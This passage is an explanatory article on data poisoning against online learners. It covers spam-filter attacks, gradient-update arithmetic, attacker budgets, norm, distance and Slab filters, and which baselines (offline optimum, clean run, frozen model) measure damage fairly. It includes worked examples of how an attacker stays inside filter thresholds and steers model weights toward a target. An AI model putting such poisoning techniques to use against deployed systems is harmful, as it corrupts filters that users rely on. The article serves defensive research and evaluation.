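# Measuring the damage of data poisoning against baselines in online learning

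## Online learning, poisoned data and the error that is counted

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model makes mistakes. Most research on it has dealt with offline learning, where the learner has the whole data set before training begins. An online learner receives examples one at a time, makes a prediction for each, and then updates its model. Spam filters, fraud detectors and tools that forecast share prices all handle streams of data like this, often from strangers. An attacker who controls a few examples in the stream can spoil predictions while the model is still learning.

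SpamBayes is an open-source filter that learns from mail labelled as spam or legitimate. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues supposed that an organisation retrains it about once a week on everyone's incoming mail. An attacker can then poison the filter without access to it, by sending messages stuffed with ordinary words. The messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, which raises the spam scores of the words in them. In the experiment, an attacker who used 90,000 words common in Usenet newsgroups and supplied 1% of the training messages (101 emails) made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Real spammers also try to manipulate training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes groups that reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts to skew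 Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018.

The 36% means little unless we know how the filter does without the attack mail, so Nelson and colleagues compared the compromised filter with a control. A more recent experiment shows how much an error rate without a baseline can exaggerate an attack's effect. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested classifiers that learn from a stream of network traffic. One of them, an ensemble named Streaming Random Patches, was given a defence that adds training samples made by the attacker's own method. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the defended classifier was wrong 84.7% of the time. The defence was responsible for that high error, because even with no labels flipped it raised the classifier's error from 6.4% to 88.8%.

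Measuring the damage from poisoning requires comparing the learner's error rate with a baseline. One possible baseline is the offline optimal classifier, which a researcher chooses with access to all the clean data to minimize error on that data. Regret theory similarly compares a learner's total loss with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Either comparison first requires deciding which errors to count.

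### The protocol and a single update

SpamBayes relearns in batches. Work on online learning usually shrinks the batch to one example, and the learner repeats four steps:

1. It receives an input x(t), for instance the word counts of a message.
2. It predicts a label with its current model, θ(t).
3. It sees the label y(t) that comes with the input.
4. It updates the model to θ(t+1).

The third step is somewhat idealised, because labels can arrive long after the prediction, as they do in fraud detection. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to buffer the examples until their labels arrive and then test and update the model on the whole chunk.

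For the fourth step, a standard method is online gradient descent. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write it as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t))

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner takes a small step the other way, and the learning rate η scales that step. Their learner is a logistic regression classifier with labels +1 and −1. It predicts the sign of the score θ·x, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), and the update works out as

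θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η y x / (1 + exp(y θ·x))

A toy spam filter has two features, the number of times a message contains "invoice" and the number of times it contains "meeting". A label of +1 means spam and −1 means legitimate. The current weights are (1, −0.5) and η = 0.5. A colleague's message contains each word once, so x = (1, 1), the score is 0.5, and the filter predicts spam. The label then arrives as −1. The denominator is 1 + exp(−0.5), about 1.607, so each weight falls by 0.311 and the weights become (0.689, −0.811). The same message would now score −0.122 and reach the inbox.

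Suppose an attacker sends the next message, which contains the same two words and enters the stream labeled as spam. The same formula raises each weight by 0.265. The score rises back to 0.408, undoing the correction from one clean example, and the filter will again misclassify the next honest message containing those words.

### The budget and the attacker's aim

A poisoned example is one that an attacker has inserted into the stream or altered. The budget is the number or share of examples that the attacker may insert or alter.

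Insertion is usually easier than alteration. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), a study of offline learning, allows only added data because systems constantly take in new reviews and feedback, whereas an attacker would have to break into the system to change stored data. For streams, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) lets the attacker rewrite up to K examples, while the 2019 work by Wang and colleagues lets the attacker insert up to K. This difference affects later comparisons because the learner still sees every clean example after an insertion but loses up to K of them after an alteration. Part of any extra error after an alteration may therefore come simply from having less good data.

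Counting an attacker's budget in examples can make an attack look smaller than it is. When Nelson and colleagues raised the attack mail to 2% of the messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original data set. A fixed number of poisoned examples also becomes a smaller share of the stream as it grows, so 100 poisoned examples are 10% of a stream of 1,000 but 0.1% of a stream of 100,000. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which concerns learners that work through a series of tasks, separates the number of poisoned tasks from the size of each perturbation. It calls attacks "frequent" only when the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the run.

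The attacker's aim depends on when the model does its work. If someone trains a classifier on a stream and only afterwards puts it into service, all that matters is the final model. An attack with this aim is semi-online, and Wang and Chaudhuri formulate it as

maximise f(θ(T)), with at most K altered examples

where T is the length of the stream and f is some measure of harm, such as the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh example. Wang and colleagues study a version in which the attacker has a target model θ* in mind and succeeds if the final model lands within a small distance ε of it, that is, if ‖θ(T) − θ*‖ ≤ ε.

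Other classifiers make decisions throughout their training, as a share-price tool does. A fully-online attack aims at the learner's errors over the whole stream. In the 2018 formulation the attacker maximises the sum of f(θ(t)) over t = 1, …, T. The 2019 formulation uses the loss on the clean examples that actually turn up:

maximise Σ ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t)), summed over all t not in I

where I is the set of time steps that hold poisoned examples.

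The label "fully-online" also covers attackers with different knowledge. In both papers the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the defence. The 2018 attacker also knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and may attack at any position. The fully-online attacker of 2019 knows the stream only up to the present and can insert examples only at positions fixed beforehand. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) emphasises that even without foresight, an attacker on a stream has one advantage over an offline attacker, because they may be able to observe how earlier poison affected the learner and adapt the next example.

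An attack that is good for one aim can be poor for the other. Wang and Chaudhuri searched for the best block of consecutive examples to alter. Against learners with a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, they found it at the end of the stream for the semi-online aim and at the beginning for the fully-online aim. This makes sense because late poison leaves few clean examples to correct the final model, while early poison can affect the most predictions. When the learning rate shrank fast, the beginning was best for both aims, probably because later examples could barely change the model.

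### Which mistakes count

Online error is the share of clean examples in the stream that the learner mispredicts when they arrive:

online error = (wrong predictions at times t not in I) / (number of times t not in I)

Wang and colleagues refer to an error rate but give only the numerator of this fraction, which is a count. Dividing by the number of clean examples makes streams of different lengths comparable. If 100 of the 1,000 examples in a stream are poisoned, the denominator is 900.

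The error count excludes poisoned examples because their labels are part of the attack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned with false labels. A learner that resists the attack completely gets all 900 clean examples right but disagrees with all 100 false labels, so its error over all the examples is 10%. A second learner agrees with the attacker on all 100 and gets 90 clean examples wrong. Its error is 9%, so it looks better than the first. On clean examples alone, the first learner's error is 0% and the second's is 10%, which correctly ranks the first as better. Researchers who planted the poisoned examples can exclude them, but the operator of a working spam filter generally doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

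The timing of scoring matters for a similar reason. The toy filter above misclassified the colleague's message before the update and classified it correctly afterward. Scoring after the update would have missed an error that affected a user, and tested the model on an example it had just learned from. Predicting first and learning second is usually called prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation. It is sound because, as Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh (2025) state in *OEUVRE*, the model in use at time t has learned only from the first t − 1 examples, so example t lies outside its training data.

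Prequential scores include the mistakes of the first few steps, when the model has learned almost nothing, so Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, describe them as more pessimistic than scores on a separate test set. These early mistakes happen whether or not anyone attacks. An average over the whole stream may also be a poor guide to the current model, a problem for which Pardeshi and colleagues designed a separate estimator. Damage from a fully-online attack should be measured over the whole run, but for a semi-online attack it makes more sense to test the final model on fresh clean examples.

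### Filters and what they throw away

Many defences try to stop poisoned examples before they update the model. Steinhardt and colleagues describe such a defence by its feasible set, the input-label pairs it lets through to the learner. In the online version of Wang and colleagues, examples inside the set update the model and the filter discards the rest. Wang and Chaudhuri instead move an outlying example to a permitted point. The learner predicts before the filter acts, so its prediction on a clean example counts towards online error even if the filter then discards the example.

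Three rules recur in this work. In them, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres (average inputs) of the two classes, μ_y is the centre of the class given by the label, and τ is the threshold.

- The norm rule accepts an example if ‖x‖ ≤ τ, so it limits the size of the input and ignores the label.
- The distance-to-centre rule accepts it if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ.
- The Slab rule accepts it if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ. This measures how far the input lies from its class centre along the line joining the two centres, multiplied by the distance between them. Movement at right angles to that line costs nothing.

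The four examples below show how the rules differ. The centres are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the thresholds are 3 for the norm, 2 for the distance and 8 for Slab. All four examples have the label +1, and each column applies one rule by itself.

| Example | Norm | Distance to centre | Slab score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at (2, 2.5) | 3.2, discarded | 2.5, discarded | 0, accepted |
| Clean, at (−0.5, 0) | 0.5, accepted | 2.5, discarded | 10, discarded |
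| Poisoned by a flipped label, at (−2, 0) | 2, accepted | 4, discarded | 16, discarded |
| Poisoned more cautiously, at (0.5, −1) | 1.1, accepted | 1.8, accepted | 6, accepted |

The norm rule misses the flipped label because the input itself is ordinary. All three rules miss the cautious attacker, who knows the thresholds and stays within them, and each rule discards at least one clean example. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also apply a norm limit with the other two rules, and they compute the class centres from a clean initial data set that the attacker cannot alter. That last assumption matters a lot. In offline experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, test error had an approximate upper bound of 7% when the defence knew the true centres, even after the attacker had added 30% poisoned data. When the defence estimated the centres from the poisoned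 data instead, the attacker could shift the filter and drive the error to 40%.

A tighter threshold restricts the attacker more, but it also removes more of the clean data. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds that let through 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of the clean data in the stream, so at the strictest setting the learner never updates on 70% of the clean examples. They also note that if every clean input has norm 1 and the threshold is below 1, the filter discards all of the clean data and the learner updates only on the attacker's examples.

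## What the poisoned learner is compared with

Suppose a spam filter with a defence has worked through a poisoned stream, and its online error is 15%. To turn that figure into a measure of harm, a researcher subtracts the error of a reference:

gap = poisoned learner's error − reference's error

Once a run is over, the learner's error is fixed, so the gap between that error and the reference depends on which reference is used. There are five to choose from, and for the same run the largest gap can be more than twice the smallest.

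### The five references

The offline optimal classifier comes from a class H of classifiers that the researcher fixes in advance, such as all linear classifiers. It is the member h of H that makes the fewest errors on the clean part of the stream, so it minimises

Σ 1[h(x(t)) ≠ y(t)], summed over all t not in I

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, and I is again the set of poisoned time steps. The gap shows how far the learner fell short of the best that one fixed classifier of that kind could have done. Wang and colleagues used this reference in their 2019 experiments.

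The best fit to the poisoned stream is the classifier that minimises the same sum over every t, including the poisoned steps. An analyst would get this classifier by collecting the whole stream, including the false labels, and training on it offline without a defence. Comparing the online learner with it shows whether the learner handled the bad data better or worse than plain offline training would have.

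Unlike both of these classifiers, the best classifier for the underlying distribution does not depend on which examples happened to arrive. If the clean examples are independent draws from some distribution, it is the member of H with the lowest probability of mislabelling a fresh draw. This reference is popular in theoretical work because it lets people prove results about all learners at once. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves such a result for a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability p. The learner sees a series of tosses, a share η of which the adversary may alter, and has to predict one more. The reference is min(p, 1 − p), the error probability of someone who knows p and always predicts the likelier side. Against any learner, some adversary can force an error that exceeds this reference by at least a constant times √η, so quadrupling the share of tosses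 the adversary may alter doubles the lower bound on the excess.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* uses a similar measure, the excess risk, which is a model's expected loss over all the tasks minus the smallest expected loss any single model could achieve. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, neither the attacker nor the defender knows the true distributions. With real data, a researcher can only estimate that smallest loss, for instance on a large set of fresh clean examples. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) use synthetic data and generate the clean labels from their own rule, so they know the best classifier exactly. They report the learner's distance from it on a scale where 0 means the learner predicts the clean labels perfectly and 1 means it predicts the attacker's labels perfectly.

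The clean run uses the same learner, with the same starting weights, learning rate and defence, on the stream without the poisoned examples. The difference in errors between the poisoned run and the clean run is the attack damage, because only the attacker's examples cause it.

Finally, the operator could have switched off updates and kept the starting model, so poisoned examples could not have affected it. A positive gap to this frozen model means that learning did more harm than good under this attack.

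### One run, four gaps

An invented stream shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Of its 1,000 examples, 100 are poisoned, and the defended learner mispredicts 135 of the 900 clean ones, or 15%. The table gives the errors of four baselines on the same 900 examples.

| Reference | Errors | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline optimal classifier | 27 | 3% | 12 points |
| Best fit to the poisoned stream | 54 | 6% | 9 points |
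| Clean run | 81 | 9% | 6 points |
| Frozen starting model | 90 | 10% | 5 points |

The best classifier for the distribution is missing because nobody could count its errors without knowing the distribution. If it belongs to the same class H, it makes at least 27 errors here, the minimum for that class, so the learner's gap to it on these examples is at most 12 points.

The attack causes 6 points of damage. With correct subtractions, someone who wanted the attack to look serious could still report 12 points, and someone promoting the defence could report 5. Half of the 12-point gap would remain without the attack.

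The best fit to the poisoned stream makes twice as many errors on the clean examples as the offline optimum, but at least 27 fewer on the poisoned ones, because it matches some of their false labels. Over all 1,000 examples it would do at least as well as the offline optimum, so baselines, like learners, need to be scored on the clean examples alone.

Theorists have to make the same decision about scoring. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) counts the losses as they were before the adversary changed them. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, counts them after the change. Ito explains that the corrupted losses make sense when the adversary corrupts the experts' actual predictions, since the player really suffers those losses, and that the true losses make sense when the adversary corrupts only what the player observes.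 False labels on mail usually belong to the second case, because a colleague's message is still legitimate when an attacker has labelled it as spam. The two totals can't differ by more than 2C, where C is the corruption level, so the choice matters little for small attacks.

A bigger weakness of the poisoned fit is that the attacker can change it. Suppose a cleverer attacker uses the same 100 examples to raise the learner's clean errors from 135 (15%) to 153 (17%) and the poisoned fit's from 54 (6%) to 108 (12%). The gap between them shrinks from 9 percentage points to 5, although the attack does more damage. The poisoned fit is therefore a poor baseline for measuring damage, even if it is a fair one for comparing online with offline training on the same bad data.

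### How optimal is the optimum?

The invented stream came with a known offline optimum of 27. With real data, the optimum has to be computed, which can be hard even for linear classifiers. Standard methods quickly find a line or plane that separates the two classes perfectly, if one exists. Otherwise, minimising the number of errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of features grows.

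An exact method exists for small problems. He and Little (2023) prove in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that with D features it is enough to try the boundaries that pass through D of the data points, in both orientations. With two features and 900 examples, there is one line through each pair of points, or 404,550 lines, and a computer can check them all. With ten features, the same 900 examples give about 9 × 10²² candidate boundaries. The method's running time grows roughly as N^(D+1) for N examples.

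Researchers often use logistic regression as a substitute for the classifier with the fewest errors. They minimise the logistic loss, which is easy to minimise, and hope that few errors will follow. How well this works varies a lot. On a data set of 89 points, He and Little's exact classifier made 4 errors (95.51% accuracy) and logistic regression made 9 (89.89%). On one of 975 points, they made 54 errors (94.46%) and 58 (94.05%). More data doesn't guarantee a close match. On 51,433 points with three features, even an approximate version of He and Little's method reached 86.58% accuracy on the data it was fitted to, while logistic regression reached 79.69%.

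A stand-in for the true optimum makes at least as many errors as the optimum does on the same data. If it makes more, the reference error is too high, and the gap between it and the learner's error is too small. For the small data set above, the reference error would be 5.6 percentage points too high, which is about as large as the total attack damage in the invented stream.

The substitution does more harm when the data are poisoned. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) describes logistic regression and similar methods as more sensitive to outliers than a classifier that minimises the error count. This is because the logistic loss depends on how wrong a score is. A misclassified example with label +1 has a logistic loss of 0.74 if its score is −0.1 and 10.0 if its score is −10, but counts as one error in either case. An attacker can therefore change the fitted model a lot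 with a few extreme examples. If a researcher uses logistic regression as the best fit to the poisoned stream, some of the reference's error comes from the fitting method.

Even a true optimum has an advantage over the learner, because the researcher picks it after seeing the answers. Suppose the learner has to predict tosses of a fair coin, and H contains two classifiers, "always heads" and "always tails". After three tosses, the researcher picks whichever did better. That classifier has made no errors if all three tosses match, which happens a quarter of the time, and one error otherwise. Its average error is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 25%, although nobody can predict a fair coin with an expected error below 50%. With 900 tosses the average is about 48.7%, so the advantage mostly disappears when there are many examples and few classifiers to choose from.

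The same happens with real data. He and Little repeatedly fitted their exact classifier to four fifths of a data set and tested it on the remaining fifth. With 72 points and five features, its error was 18.25% on the data it was fitted to and 38.67% on the rest. With 975 points and three features, the errors were 5.51% and 5.85%. A researcher who wants to know how well such a classifier could do on new data should measure its error on new data. The error on the stream itself is also a legitimate reference, and regret theory uses it, but it can be lower than any real classifier would achieve on new data.

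The gap also depends on the class H. If a researcher adds curved boundaries to a class of straight ones, the minimum number of errors can only fall or stay the same. If the best curved boundary in the invented stream makes 9 errors instead of 27, the reference drops from 3% to 1% and the gap widens from 12 points to 14, even though the learner and the attack are unchanged.

At the extreme, the offline optimum has no errors and carries no information. A classical formula by Cover, which He and Little build on, counts the ways in which a linear boundary can split N points in general position (roughly, points with no special alignment):

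2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a straight line can reproduce all but two of them. For 900 points with 784 features, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, it covers practically every labelling. Someone could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still find a linear classifier without a single error. The gap to that classifier would simply be the learner's own error rate. The class should therefore match what the online learner can represent, and the number of examples should be large compared with the number of features.

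### What takes the place of the poison

The clean run avoids these problems because it does not require a search for a best classifier. The difficulty is deciding what the stream would have looked like without the attacker.

If the attacker altered examples, the researcher can put the originals back. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) studies image streams in which an adversary has perturbed some of the images, so each attacked image has a clean original. If the attacker inserted examples, there is no original to restore. The researcher can either skip the poisoned slots, which shortens the stream from 1,000 examples to 900, or fill them with fresh clean examples to keep its length.

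The 81 errors in the invented stream came from skipping the poisoned examples. With 100 extra clean examples in their place, the learner would probably do a little better. Suppose it makes 72 errors on the original 900, or 8%. The attack damage is then 7 percentage points instead of 6, and the additional point comes from losing those 100 clean examples.

The right version depends on whether the attacker's examples add to the honest ones or replace them. Spam that arrives on top of the normal mail doesn't displace any honest messages, so skipping fits that case. If a system takes a fixed number of examples a day, each poisoned one takes a place that an honest one could have had, so filling is more accurate. Wang and colleagues test both cases. In their semi-online tests, the attacker adds poison to the end of a complete clean stream. In their fully-online tests, the stream has a fixed length,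 and at each step the learner gets either a poisoned example or a clean draw from the training set. A paper that reports a clean run for the second type of stream should therefore state whether it skipped or filled.

Smaller details can also distort the comparison. When the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t, skipping 100 slots moves the last clean example from step 1,000 to step 900, where the learning rate is about 5% higher. The two runs then differ in more than the poison, unless the researcher keeps the original step numbers. Random choices inside the learner can have a similar effect. Nwokoye and colleagues fixed the random seeds in all their experiments to compare the attacked and unattacked runs directly.

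If the defence computes its filter from the stream, the clean run should recompute the filter from the clean stream, because any shift the attacker causes in the filter is part of the damage.

### Switching learning off

How useful a frozen model is as a reference depends on how good it was at the start. Wang and colleagues start their learner with all weights at zero, so the frozen model gives every input a score of zero and can't tell the classes apart. Almost any learner would beat it. Margiotta and colleagues let their learner converge on clean data before they begin the attack. Their starting model is already about as good as it will get, so freezing it gives nearly the same result as a clean run.

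Most of the evidence on this baseline comes from test-time adaptation, in which a trained image classifier keeps updating itself on unlabelled images while people are using it. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) mixed poisoned images into the incoming stream and counted errors only on other users' benign images. They reported the error of the frozen model, an unattacked run and several attacked runs, so we can compare the attacked runs with both the frozen model and the unattacked run. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C are sets of corrupted photographs with 10 and 100 classes. TENT and TTAC are adaptation methods, and TENT makes the model more confident in its own predictions.

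| Method, images and attack | Frozen model | No attack | Under attack | Gap to frozen model | Gap to clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAC, CIFAR10-C, new low-entropy attack | 43.8% | 17.4% | 34.0% | −9.8 | +16.6 |
| TENT, CIFAR10-C, new high-entropy attack | 43.8% | 19.7% | 73.9% | +30.1 | +54.1 |
| TENT, CIFAR100-C, new high-entropy attack | 46.2% | 60.3% | 92.1% | +45.9 | +31.8 |
| TENT, CIFAR100-C, older "adversarial poisoning" attack | 46.2% | 60.3% | 33.9% | −12.4 | −26.4 |

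The attack almost doubled TTAC's error, but the frozen model did even worse, so an operator who expected exactly this attack should still have left adaptation on. With TENT on the same images, the operator should have switched adaptation off.

On CIFAR100-C, TENT's error under the high-entropy attack was 46 points higher than the frozen model's, but 14 of those points were there before any attack. The older attack reduced TENT's error by 26 points, presumably because the poisoned images disrupted updates that were already going wrong. The measured attack damage is negative in this case, but it would be odd to conclude that the attack made the system safer, because the unattacked learner was a bad one.

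Learning can also do harm when there is no attacker. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared three adaptation methods with a frozen model on 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. On average, adaptation raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points, but each method did worse than the frozen model in 6 or 7 of the combinations. These were mostly mild corruptions on which the frozen model was already right at least 90% of the time. Doing worse than a frozen model is therefore not proof of an attack, but it is a good reason to pause learning, whatever the cause.

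### A shared baseline or the learner's own

For measuring an attack, the serious candidates are the offline optimum and the clean run, and there is a good case for each.

The offline optimum is the same for every learner and every defence on a given stream, so once a researcher has computed it, anyone can measure a new defence on the same scale. It also indicates how hard the task is. An online error of 15% is poor if some fixed classifier of the same kind has an error of 3%, but rather good if none can get below 14%. This matters most when comparing results across data sets, because the best possible error differs between them.

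Within a single stream, the gap to the offline optimum ranks defences exactly as the raw error rate does, because we subtract the optimum's 3% error from every learner's error. A large gap can also result either from an attacker who did a lot of damage or from a learner that was slow even without the attack, and the gap alone can't distinguish between them.

The clean run does make that distinction, but each learner has its own clean run. Suppose filter A is the learner from the invented stream, with an error of 15% under attack and 9% without. Filter B has an error of 13% under attack and 5% without. The attack raises A's error by 6 points and B's by 8, so A appears more robust. But B makes fewer mistakes with or without an attack, so an operator should choose B. A designer can even make a learner appear more robust by increasing its error when it isn't attacked.

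Nwokoye and colleagues report an extreme case, in which they applied their defence to a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as the stream comes in. The defended tree's accuracy was 5.8% whether the attacker flipped none, 40% or all of the training labels, so its gap to its own clean run was zero. Without the defence or an attack, the tree reached 94.2%. The two accuracies add up to 100%, and together with the reported precision they suggest that the undefended tree put all the traffic in the more common class and the defended tree put it all in the rarer one. Always choosing the common class gives an error of 5.8%, and an offline optimum could have done at least that well, so the defended tree's gap to that optimum is at least 88 points.

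The clean run is still the better reference for measuring how much harm an attacker did, because a comparison with the offline optimum does not show this. But a paper should always report the clean run's error alongside the gap between the poisoned and clean runs, so that readers can see whether the learner worked without the attack.

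## The 2019 study that set online error beside an offline optimal classifier

At the end of their 2018 paper on attacks, Wang and Chaudhuri listed online defences among the open problems. Wang and colleagues took this up in a May 2019 paper, whose first version covered only semi-online attacks. A later revision added fully-online experiments, with plots of the learner's online error alongside the error of an offline optimal classifier. This research also became the last part of Yizhen Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Machine Learning in Adversarial Setting with Provable Guarantee*, which, according to its abstract, offers practical guidance on choosing a defence and its parameters.

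### The fully-online experiments

The learner was the logistic regression classifier described earlier, updated by online gradient descent. It worked on four tasks with two classes each.

| Data set | Task | Features | Training examples | Stream length | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | Benign or malignant tumour | 9 | 400 | 400 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
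| FashionMNIST | Bag or sandal | 784 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Before each run, the researchers drew 10% of the positions in the stream at random and gave them to the attacker. A stream of 1,000 examples therefore held 100 poisoned ones and 900 clean ones. In a second set of runs, the attacker got 20% of the positions.

The researchers considered the existing fully-online attacks too slow for long streams with many features, or too dependent on knowing the whole clean stream in advance. They built three simpler ones from semi-online attacks. On each turn, the attacker starts from the learner's current model and tries to push it towards a target model with a high loss over the stream. The Straight attack places its example on the line from the current model to the target. The Greedy attack picks the permitted example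 that brings the next model closest to the target. The third, which they named Semi-Online-WK after the 2018 paper, chooses several examples together to maximise the loss on clean validation data.

The researchers tested each attack against the norm, distance-to-centre and Slab filters at the five strengths listed earlier, which kept from 30% to 100% of the clean examples. Even the weakest setting offers some defence, since a threshold just loose enough to admit every clean example still blocks anything more extreme. They called a defence effective if the highest error among the attacks was low, which is sensible because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

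Slab was the most effective filter on all four data sets, and the norm filter was the least effective overall. The distance-to-centre filter beat the norm filter on Breast Cancer and both image tasks, but not on IMDB. When the attacker controlled 20% of the stream, the error was still low with Slab but high with the norm filter. With the distance-to-centre filter, it was typically below the share of poisoned examples.

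Errors were highest on IMDB and lowest on Breast Cancer, with the two image tasks in between. On IMDB with a weak filter, the learner could misclassify more clean examples than there were poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples and 900 clean ones, this means an online error above 11.1%.

Wang and colleagues explain this order by how hard each task is to learn. Breast Cancer has only nine features, so clean examples quickly undo the effect of poison, while on IMDB the poison can take effect faster than the model learns. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the image tasks have almost eight times as many as IMDB. The researchers point out that the images are more alike in structure because they are centred and similar in size.

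The design also does not rule out that IMDB had the highest error partly because its stream ended early in the learner's training. The learner starts from zero and needs time to become accurate with or without an attacker. The study reports that it reaches high accuracy after one pass through each training set, but the clean examples in an IMDB stream amount to only 9% of a pass, against 11% for the image tasks and 90% for Breast Cancer. The learning rate for Breast Cancer was also five times as high.

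### Why the best filter is a moderate one

The online error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, and it rose when the filter was stricter or looser.

This happens because a strict filter removes clean examples but not poisoned ones, leaving the learner with fewer clean examples to learn from and to repair the damage. In a stream of 1,000 examples, all 100 poisoned ones pass the filter and update the model at every setting, because the attackers know the filter and stay inside its feasible set. At the 30% setting, only 270 of the 900 clean examples get through, or 2.7 for each poisoned one. That ratio rises to 6.3 at 70% and 9 at 100%.

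What the strict filter gains in return is that each poisoned example does less harm. One update moves the weights by

η‖x‖ / (1 + exp(y θ·x))

which is never more than η‖x‖. Suppose that 90% of the clean inputs have a norm of at most 10, while the largest has a norm of 20. If the operator loosens the norm filter from the 90% setting to the 100% setting, the learner gets 90 more clean examples, but the attacker can now send inputs twice as large.

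Poisoned examples also tend to move a trained model further than clean ones. If the model gives a clean example with label +1 a score of 3, the fraction 1/(1 + exp(3)) is 0.047, so the update is tiny. If an attacker sends the same input with label −1, the fraction is 0.953 and the update is 20 times as large. Because examples the model already gets right barely change it, a few contradictory ones can do a lot of damage. This is why letting in the last few unusual clean examples can do more harm than good.

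The 70% to 90% range is not a general rule, because Wang and colleagues tried only five settings on short streams. In a stream of a million examples with a tenth poisoned, even the 30% setting would leave about 270,000 clean updates, so discarding clean data would probably slow the learner less and a stricter filter might do better. But a filter removes unusual examples rather than random ones, and a longer stream doesn't help if the filter removes every message of a certain kind.

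### Targets that poisoning can and cannot reach

The semi-online experiments help to explain why Slab did so well. Here the attacker added its examples after the clean stream, with a budget of 80 for Breast Cancer, 100 for each image task and 200 for IMDB. The target was the exact reverse of the model that the learner would have ended up with on clean data, with the sign of every weight flipped. The researchers then measured how closely the final model pointed in the direction of the target, using the cosine similarity

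cos(θ, θ*) = θ·θ* / (‖θ‖ ‖θ*‖)

A value of 1 means the attacker has reversed every prediction, and −1 means the model still points in the same direction as the clean model. This part of the study therefore measures damage against a clean run, although the fully-online plots use the offline classifier as their reference.

Wang and colleagues prove that the Straight attack, when used against the norm filter, gets within ε of any target of length λ once its budget exceeds C log(λ/ε), where C depends on the filter's threshold and the learning rate. The logarithm appears because each poisoned example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 10%, 22 examples leave less than a tenth of the original distance and 44 leave less than a hundredth. A stricter threshold makes C larger, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it. When the threshold is already small,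 halving it roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs.

The other two filters can make a target impossible to reach. For example, with the class centres from the earlier table, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and a Slab threshold of 8, an example labelled +1 passes only if its first feature lies between 0 and 4, and one labelled −1 only if it lies between −4 and 0. Each update adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights. The first entry of yx is zero or positive for every example that passes, so poisoned examples can never lower the first weight. An attacker who wants to make that weight negative will fail with any budget. If the threshold is 9 instead, an input with first feature −0.25 and label +1 passes, and the attacker can start to lower the weight.

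Between these extremes, the result depends on which examples the filter allows. In an example from the paper, the model has a single weight of 0.5, which the attacker wants to raise to 1. With a learning rate of 1 and a free choice of input, one example at about 1.63 is enough. If every input must be exactly 10, the attacker needs at least eight examples, and if every input must be exactly 20, at least 551. Very large inputs hardly change the model because it already gives them a high score.

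In the experiments, the norm filter never made the attacker's target impossible to reach. The slab filter made it impossible over the widest range of thresholds, even when it kept 80% of the clean examples on Breast Cancer and the image tasks and 70% on IMDB. An operator could therefore block the attacker's target and still train on most of the data. This fits the fully-online result that moderate settings worked best.

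An attacker that can't reach one particular target can still do harm. In the two-feature example above, the input (0, 1) with the label +1 passes the Slab filter at a threshold of 8. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the learning rate is 1. Eight such examples leave the first weight unchanged but raise the second to 2.05. The model then gives a clean +1 example at (2, −1.5) a score of −1.07 and misclassifies it, though it would have classified it correctly before. The proof of impossibility does not cover this kind of damage. In the experiments, however, the final model's error on fresh clean examples stayed low wherever the target was theoretically unreachable.

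### One budget and two very different results

For the fully-online setting, Wang and colleagues prove two lemmas about made-up tasks, one in which poisoning fails and one in which it succeeds. The learner starts at zero with a learning rate of 1, and a filter blocks any input with a norm above 1. The attacker may add one poisoned example after every ten clean ones. Both tasks have a perfect offline classifier, so the gap to the offline optimum is the learner's online error.

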